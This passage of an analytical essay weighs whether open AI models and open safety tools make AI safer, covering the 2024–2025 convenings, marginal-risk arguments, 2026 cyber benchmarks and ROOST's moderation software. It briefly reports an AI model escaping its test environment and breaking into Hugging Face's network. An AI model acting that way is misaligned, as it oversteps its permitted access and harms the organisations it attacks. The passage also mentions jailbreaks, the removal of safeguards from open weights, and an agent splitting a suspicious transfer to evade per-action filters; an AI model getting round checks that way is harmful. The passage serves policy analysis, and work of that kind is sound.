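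The authors set no threshold mainly because people want openness for different purposes. Their paper lists 15 possible benefits, including reproducible research, cheaper public procurement and stronger competition, and these do not all require the same parts to be open. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers needs weights it can run there, while a scientist studying bias needs the data. The authors also meant the framework as a base for stricter definitions, and they mapped the 17 items of the Model Openness Framework onto their own diagram to show how this could work.

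The authors' disagreements probably mattered too. Meta promoted its Llama models as open source, but the OSI had declared in July 2023 that the Llama 2 licence was not open source. LeCun of Meta and Maffulli of the OSI could both sign a description of a system's parts much more easily than a rule deciding whether Llama qualified.

Their reasoning holds for developers deciding what to publish and for researchers comparing releases, but it does not resolve the complaint about labels. A journalist can use the framework to ask a company exactly which datasets, code and weights it has published, though the company has no duty to reply. The convening's participants evidently saw the need for something firmer, since Tiwari recommended that governments support standard definitions of openness developed by the open source community. François and her co-authors have not supplied a standard definition,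 so a government that wants a rule today has to adopt the OSI's test, choose a class from the Model Openness Framework or write its own.

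## Whether openness makes AI safer

The claim that openness makes AI safer can mean that publishing a model makes it safer, because outsiders can examine and fix it, or that publishing safety tools, such as content filters and moderation software, makes online services and AI products safer. François has worked on both, and her co-written papers often treat them together, but the two claims need separate evidence. For example, evidence that a free moderation tool protects children does not show that releasing a powerful model was wise.

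### The 2023 letter and the second convening

The claim about models came first, in an open letter that Mozilla and Columbia coordinated in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 1,800 people signed it. *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) quoted the letter's central line, that on safety and security "openness is an antidote not a poison". The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones. The letter is good evidence that many experts held this view, but it did not test whether the view was correct.

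Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held a second convening, this time on safety, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, with more than 45 participants. Twelve of them had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background document. The French government co-sponsored the event to prepare for its AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists participants from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, along with critics of the industry from the AI Now Institute, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

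*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings published in June 2025, sets out the group's findings. François is the first of 20 listed authors and one of three contacts, so she had a larger part in it than in the first convening's paper, but its positions are still the group's.

### The case for open models

Part of the argument for openness is that it lets people scrutinize AI systems. François and colleagues gave the example of Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for interpreting what happens inside Google's Gemma models. Partial access also helps. If a filtering service returns the probability behind each verdict, and not only "safe" or "unsafe", a tester can measure how its errors change as the filter becomes stricter.

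The authors also favoured fixes that many developers make for themselves. A company that runs its own copy of a model can add filters, retrain the model and decide when to update it. A company that rents access may find that the provider has changed the model and its safeguards no longer work as expected.

The authors also argued that no model can be "aligned" for everyone, and that communities should be able to adapt models to their own cultures with local examples and guidelines. One example of the problem is Google's Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity. Early versions rated comments as more toxic simply because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", and later research found that the tool was also harsher on German than on other languages.

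All this rests on the view that safety depends on the whole system (the system stack of the first convening) at least as much as on the model. The same answer about drug doses may be useful in a pharmacist's reference tool and dangerous in a children's app, and testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The evidence is strongest that openness helps outsiders scrutinize models, since they already do this kind of research. Evidence that the research leads to safer use is weaker. When programmers fix a flaw in open source software, users who install the update are protected. A developer can release safer weights too, but anyone who prefers the old ones can keep using them.

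### The map of tools and its gaps

Much of the paper is about tools, so it bears on the second claim. The authors sorted existing tools by stage of development, from preparing data to monitoring the finished product, and by five kinds of hazard: child safety, harmful content, bias, privacy, and simple attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some combinations of stage and hazard had no tools. The authors found no open benchmark for testing a model specifically on child safety, and the available filters for child abuse images recognised only images already catalogued.

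They also compared 20 content filters. Thirteen worked only in English, one could handle images, and four came with their training data. Developers told the group they often could not tell why a filter had blocked something and had to run their own tests to find out how well it worked.

The group proposed five directions for research:

- ways for affected communities to take part in safety decisions
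- content filters that developers can adapt to more languages and media
- better maps of open safety tools, and work to fill the gaps
- safeguards for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text
- a wider account of harm, including military uses and harm to people who never use the system

On agents, the paper describes a banking assistant that can check balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Each ability looks harmless, but together they would let it replace one suspicious $30,000 transfer with three of $9,999 in the middle of the night. A filter that checks one action at a time would miss this.

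The paper focuses on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, because careless deployment causes many of today's problems and receives less attention. It leaves determined, experienced attackers for later work, and acknowledges this large gap. But people who oppose releasing powerful models worry mainly about skilled attackers, so the paper does not answer these critics.

### The case against releasing weights

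Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had served software and most AI well, but argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as by giving vetted researchers access.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, withdraw the model or ban users, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian propagandists. If the model is open, the company can publish a warning and a better version, but it cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers.

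Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. Whoever runs it can leave out the filters around it and undo much of the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. The argument that safety depends largely on the system around a model can also be used against openness, since whoever builds that system decides how safe it is, and a criminal will build one without protection.

Finally, the harm may fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose network is attacked with the model. Unlike a developer who downloads the model and can weigh its risks against its usefulness, the hospital had no say in the model's release and may gain nothing from it.

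The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* made the case again in 2026, citing a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. Another developer could train an open model to refuse more, so the result is partly due to Z.ai rather than to openness. A refusal rate also does not measure how much the model actually helped. But safeguards can be removed from any open-weight model, including one that refuses such tasks at release.

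*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified significant gaps in how the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models deal with open weights.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk an open release adds beyond that from closed models and existing technology. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a paid chatbot, keeping the weights private prevents little harm.

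Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is without open models, and considers the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Kapoor and Bommasani both attended the second convening, and Kapoor is an author of its proceedings.

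In the proceedings, François and colleagues quoted officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, instead of applying the full procedure. The officials argued that publishing security tools has helped defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway. The comparison is reasonable for small programs that test a network for known flaws. It is less convincing for a model that can find new flaws unaided, because an attacker could not easily get that ability elsewhere.

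It is reasonable to ask how much marginal risk a model adds, but the answer depends on the baseline. A developer who compares a new model with last month's open model will nearly always find that it adds little risk. Ten such releases could still add up to a large increase that no single developer caused. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Uren argued that open models had advanced so far that the debate over such limits no longer mattered. If that is right, the next open release may do little extra harm, but only because earlier releases already removed the option of restricting these abilities.

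### Evidence from 2026

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2026, Barry reported for the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two used different tests, so the later figure does not mean the gap has widened. Across a broader range of abilities, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

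The half-year lag between closed and open models partly supports each side. New dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models, where the provider can watch for misuse and defenders have some time to prepare. But an ability that a company restricts in January may be available in a freely downloadable model by July. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

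Those are tests, and it is harder to say what part open models have played in real attacks. In late October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures marked when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. But a disclosure does not show whether an attacker used the flaw, or whether the model that found it was open or closed. The marginal risk of open models also depends on how many attackers would have found another way without them.

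Open models also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network, an incident that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats as a turning point for autonomous hacking. The defenders used an open-weight model in their response. Investigators who run a model on their own machines can examine an attack without sending the evidence to another company, and without a provider's safeguards wrongly flagging their work as hacking. One case cannot show how often this matters, but an estimate of marginal risk has to subtract such benefits.

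The 2026 evidence weakens the letter's slogan, which calls openness an "antidote", more than it weakens the proceedings. Openly releasing a model of modest ability benefits research and probably adds little danger. "Antidote" is too strong a word when the model can attack networks by itself. Whether openness makes AI safer in that case depends on what closed models already offer, how long defenders have had to prepare and whether they use that time.

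### ROOST

The second claim does not depend on settling the first. Attackers cannot use a moderation console to break into a network, so someone who opposes open weights can still support open safety tools.

ROOST is François's main attempt to put this claim into practice. It grew out of work at Columbia's Institute of Global Politics and launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with over $27 million in funding. François put the figure at $28 million in her launch letter, *Launching ROOST*. She described the problem as a "market failure" in which large platforms build safety software privately, while small ones can't afford to buy it or spare the engineers to write it.

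The founding partners include the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The others are philanthropic backers, including the AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Project Liberty Institute and organisations funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Osprey, one of ROOST's two main pieces of software, is a rules engine that Discord built and donated. It checks activity on a service, such as sign-ups, posts and name changes, against rules that the service's own analysts write. One of Bluesky's rules labels new accounts from certain countries as spammers if they link to a known T-shirt spam site. Osprey therefore deals largely with behaviour, the second part of François's ABC framework.

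Coop is a console where moderators review flagged posts and accounts and decide what to do. ROOST bought the technology behind a commercial product called Cove and released Coop 1.0 in June 2026. The ROOST Model Community distributes safeguard models, which check text or images against a content policy, and helps services use them. ROOST does not build these models itself. OpenAI supplied the first, gpt-oss-safeguard, and Roblox and Mistral have since added others.

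### One report of abuse

Suppose a member of a small chat service reports an image that seems to show child sexual abuse. The service has to provide the reporting button, because ROOST does not make tools for ordinary users. Coop receives the report and can use matching software that Meta created to compare the image's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse material. If it matches one, Coop places the case in a review queue with the appropriate priority.

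A reviewer then sees the image with the surrounding conversation and the account's history, and decides whether it breaks the law or the service's rules. Coop records the decision, triggers the service's chosen penalty and sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse. American law requires such reports. According to ROOST, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place or which police force to tell. Coop now automatically adds IP address data to its reports.

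An analyst could next search Osprey for other accounts that signed in from the same address and write a rule to catch similar ones. Staff would have to transfer the information themselves, because the two tools did not yet work together when ROOST announced the release in *Coop 1.0*. If the image is new, no stored hash will match it. ROOST calls detecting new abuse material an urgent need but has left it to others.

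### What adopters have reported

The most detailed results come from a case study of Bluesky by ROOST (2026). The social network grew from about 15 million users to 39 million in under a year, and an engineer had to make every rule change in its old system. With Osprey, analysts write the rules themselves, and output rose from 13 rules a month to 22. Osprey handled over 45 million events a day and more than 100,000 enforcement actions. By early estimates, it cut the safety team's data storage costs by about 70%, or about $70,000 a year.

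These numbers show that Osprey can handle a large service and save it money, but not how many of the 100,000 daily actions were correct or whether users saw less abuse. Bluesky was also growing so fast that its analysts might have written more rules with any tool. Discord and the messaging network Matrix use Osprey too, but adoption does not measure safety either.

The evidence for Coop is thinner. The chief executive of Kyodo, a messaging platform, said Coop had transformed how the company protects children, and ROOST reported that Coop caught threats Kyodo had previously missed. Another adopter, which ROOST did not name, estimated that its annual tooling costs had fallen by about 95%. In November 2026 ROOST began independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. This research should be more informative than a count of events because it covers what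 the tools catch and miss.

### Doubts about open safety tools

Some of ROOST's money and code come from companies whose own products need policing. François has stressed that ROOST is a nonprofit and "not a corporate membership organization". Open licences also give users some protection, because they can keep and change the code if a sponsor leaves. But a funder could still influence what ROOST builds next, for example by paying for a tool that suits its own product.

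Upkeep is a more immediate problem. By May 2026, fifteen months after the launch, ROOST had received many outside contributions but had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team. Safety software needs constant updates because abusers change their methods, and a small service that relies on Coop has few alternatives if they stop.

Abusers can also read the code. Osprey's code would show them how the engine works, but a service can keep its rules private. Open safeguard models are more exposed, because an attacker can study a downloaded copy without anyone noticing, and ROOST cannot recall it. The same access lets outside researchers find and report what the models miss. The worst likely result is a filter that misses more than it should, which is a much smaller danger than a general model that can hack.

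The hardest problem for small services is staffing. ROOST (2025) reported that small and mid-size safety teams were overloaded, and Tech Coalition's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch* notes that many companies have no dedicated child safety specialists. ROOST has acknowledged that Coop was too complex for such teams to install easily, and simplified it for version 1.0. The safety company Musubi offers a hosted version, so a service does not have to run the software itself, but it still needs people to write its policies, review reports and make decisions.
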